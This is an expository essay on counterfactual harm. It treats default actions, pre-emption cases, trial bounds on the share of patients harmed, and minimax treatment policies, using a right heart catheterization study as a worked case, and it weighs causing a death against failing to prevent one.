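The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not that one is likely. It also supports the harm-averse objective less than it first appears to, because maximising V is guaranteed to avoid strictly harmful actions only if the system knows how treatment affects each kind of patient. The system could not determine from outcome data which of the two worlds it was in.

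### Changing the default action

The number of people a treatment harms depends on the default. Keeping the assumption that the three traits are independent, the numbers harmed per 100 patients are:

| Default action | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 |

Suppose a patient dies untreated. Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default for a bystander with no duty to help, so the bystander has failed to benefit the patient but has not harmed them. For a doctor who ignored guidelines requiring Treatment 1, the default is Treatment 1, and doing nothing harms 30 patients in 100.

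Each treatment harms 16 patients in 100 compared with the other. With any positive λ, the objective favours whichever treatment is the default. The result can therefore depend on which drug doctors already use, even though the drugs and the patients are the same in both cases.

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to the user. They compare it to choosing a control group, since a treatment can be effective only in comparison with something else. That is a good defence of the definition, but an evaluator must still justify the default to justify the ranking that depends on it.

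### Pre-emption and other hard cases

Cases of pre-emption cause problems whatever the default is. In one that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so a simple comparison implies that Alice did him no harm.

The proposed solution is to count only some of the ways an action affects the outcome. If we hold Eve's behaviour fixed, so that she still steals nothing, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice left them alone. Alice's theft therefore did "direct" harm, though its total harm was zero.

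It can be hard to decide which kind of harm matters. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In a second case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say that the theft harmed Bob, but the shooting arguably did not. The two cases have the same causal structure, so any formula that uses only that structure and the value of the outcomes must treat them the same way. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, and accept that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer. In these cases, choosing which harm to measure is a moral judgement that has to be made before the formula is applied.

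The earlier comparison of safety filters with the next best source used total harm, not direct harm.

Other definitions have their own problems. Under one, an action is harmful only if it causes something bad in itself, such as pain or death, so stealing half of someone's lottery winnings might not count. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern ask whether the action caused a person's wellbeing to fall below a default level. Richens and colleagues object with the case of a drowning soldier. One sniper will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. Richens and colleagues argue that although the soldier dies either way, the officer is to blame under this definition for not trying, because we can imagine a rescue in which the first sniper holds his fire.

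### What a trial can reveal

A drug trial has the same limitation as the MASAI screening trial, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Let p₀ be the survival rate without treatment, p₁ the rate with it, and h the share of patients who would live only if untreated.

Everyone in this group would survive untreated, so h cannot exceed p₀. They would all die if treated, so h cannot exceed 1 − p₁ either. The remaining untreated survivors, p₀ − h, would also survive treatment, so they cannot outnumber all treated survivors. This means that h is at least p₀ − p₁, and it can't be negative. Together,

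max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.8, h can be as low as 0 or as high as 0.2. If h is 0, treatment saves 30 patients in 100 and kills none who would have lived. If h is 0.2, it saves 50 and kills 20.

These bounds are the same for both treatments, so the trial cannot show that one of them harms nobody. More patients would make the estimates of p₀ and p₁ more precise but would not narrow the bounds. Post-mortems might show that an allergic reaction killed 20 patients in 100, but not how many of those 20 the disease would have killed anyway.

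*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) gives a general version of this result. Under the usual assumptions, data can determine an expected counterfactual loss, up to a constant, only if the loss is additive, which means it is a sum of separate terms for each possible outcome. If 1 means survival and 0 means death, harm is Y₀(1 − Y₁) = Y₀ − Y₀Y₁. The product Y₀Y₁ depends on whether the same person would survive both with and without treatment, so harm is not additive.

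Information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose a test divides the patients in the example into two equal groups:

| Group | Survival untreated, with Treatment 1 and with Treatment 2 | Possible harm from Treatment 1 | Possible harm from Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prognosis | 90%, 96%, 80% | 0–4% | 10–20% |
| Poor prognosis | 10%, 64%, 80% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Everyone | 50%, 80%, 80% | 0–7% | 5–15% |

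It is now clear that Treatment 2 harms some patients. Doctors can also choose the right treatment for each group using survival rates alone, without an extra penalty for harm. If they give Treatment 1 to the first group and Treatment 2 to the second, 88% of patients survive.

When such information is unavailable, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm in place of the true value. In their example, this gives both treatments a harm of 0.2, so the two tie again. It would also lead a doctor with λ above 1.5 to withhold Treatment 1, even though that treatment harms nobody.

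A causal model can give a single figure for harm, but the figure depends on the model's assumptions. Richens and colleagues apply one to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They find that lowering the dose slightly from the most effective one, 19.3 mg a day, would cut expected harm by 90% and reduce the average benefit by only 2%. However, under their formula and parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is only about 0.005 points on a symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. The expected harm is so small partly because the model assumes that some of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at any dose. A trial can't test this assumption, because no patient takes two different doses at once.

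Evaluators have a similar problem in working out how much harm an AI system expects to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that different internal models of the world can produce the same behaviour. Evaluators who see only a system's decisions and their results can therefore determine only a range for the harm it expects to do.

### Choosing a policy without knowing who is harmed

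Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, look for treatment policies that limit the damage if h, the harmed share, turns out to be high. Let G be the value of saving a patient who would have died untreated, L the loss from killing one who would have lived, and c the cost of treating anyone. The expected gain from treating a patient is then

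G(p₁ − p₀) − (L − G)h − c

If L equals G, the term with h disappears, and a trial provides all the necessary data. If L and G differ, Ben-Michael and colleagues compare each policy with a reference policy and choose the one whose worst possible loss is smallest.

The choice of reference can change the decision. Suppose doctors are considering Treatment 2, killing a patient is three times as bad as saving one is good (G = 1, L = 3), and treatment costs nothing. The gain from treating is then 0.3 − 2h, which is between −0.1 and 0.3.

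| Reference policy | Worst loss from treating | Worst loss from not treating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0.1 | 0 | Don't treat |
| Always treat | 0 | 0.3 | Treat |
| The best choice if h were known | 0.1 | 0.3 | Treat |

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to right heart catheterization, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a tube into the artery leading to the lungs. Their data covered 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. They estimated that it raised the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points on average. However, the procedure can also lead to treatment that saves a patient's life.

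They varied L from half of G to twice G. In the simplest policies, doctors used the procedure only on patients whose estimated chance of surviving two months was below a cut-off. With equal weights, the cut-off was 50% for most patients, and those with a do-not-resuscitate order never had the procedure. Nobody had it when L was high enough, but when L was low enough, almost everyone without such an order had it, and so did most of those with one, even though it was harmful on average.

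More detailed policies, based on up to ten clinical variables, showed the same trade-off:

| Policy | Patients it might harm | Patients it might fail to help | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it on almost everyone | Up to 30% | Almost none | Most |
| Weight both failures equally | Up to 6% | Up to about 18% | Fewest |
| Use it on almost no one | Almost none | Up to 25% | In between |

These percentages are worst cases, and the true ones could be much lower. Doctors also didn't choose patients for the procedure at random, so the estimates assume that the recorded data account for every important difference between patients who had it and those who didn't. If the patients who had it were sicker in ways the records missed, the procedure would look more dangerous than it is.

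The policy with equal weights should have the fewest expected deaths, since it aims to maximise survival. Doctors so cautious that they hardly ever used the procedure would kill almost nobody with it, but more of their patients would die overall than under equal weights.

### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Richens and colleagues think that, by many people's ethics, a death that a treatment causes should count for more than one it fails to prevent. They say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, but give no data for this. Medicine's principle of "first, do no harm" puts the duty not to injure patients above the duty to help them. Ben-Michael and colleagues also mention the trolley problem, in which a driver can save five people by turning his trolley onto a track where it will kill one. People who think he shouldn't turn it believe that killing is worse than letting die,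 even when more people die as a result.

The principle is easiest to accept as a tie-breaker. Treatments 1 and 2 save equally many patients, so preferring Treatment 1, which kills nobody, doesn't increase total deaths. But it still leaves some patients worse off. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die with Treatment 1, 16 would have lived with Treatment 2.

The principle is much harder to defend when following it leads to more deaths. Suppose a new version of Treatment 2 causes the fatal allergy in only 10% of patients, which raises its recovery rate to 90%. Compared with Treatment 1, it saves 15 more patients in 100 who would have died untreated and kills 5 who would have lived. A decision-maker with λ above 2, who counts harm more than three times as much as benefit, would still choose Treatment 1, and 10 more patients in every 100 would die.

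Before anyone knows who has the allergy, every patient has a 90% chance of surviving with the new drug and an 80% chance with Treatment 1. A patient who cares only about surviving would choose the new drug. A doctor who refuses to prescribe it because it might kill her patient therefore lowers his chance of survival to avoid causing his death herself.

This argument is weaker when some people bear a risk for the benefit of others. The man on the side track was in no danger until the driver considered turning, and he gains nothing from the turn. A patient who accepts a drug takes the risk for his own benefit. Giving harm extra weight is therefore more reasonable when a policy endangers people who haven't agreed to it and don't expect to gain from it.

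Doctors and developers may also overestimate how much good their treatments or systems do. Requiring several expected benefits for each expected harm would protect people from that optimism. But this extra weight on harm corrects for bad estimates, so it should shrink as the evidence improves.

Finding out whom a treatment harms is often better than arguing about how much the harm should count. In the original example, doctors with a reliable allergy test could give Treatment 2 to the 80 patients in 100 who can tolerate it, all of whom would live, and Treatment 1 to the other 20, of whom 16 would live. The recovery rate would rise from 80% to 96%, and neither drug would kill anyone.
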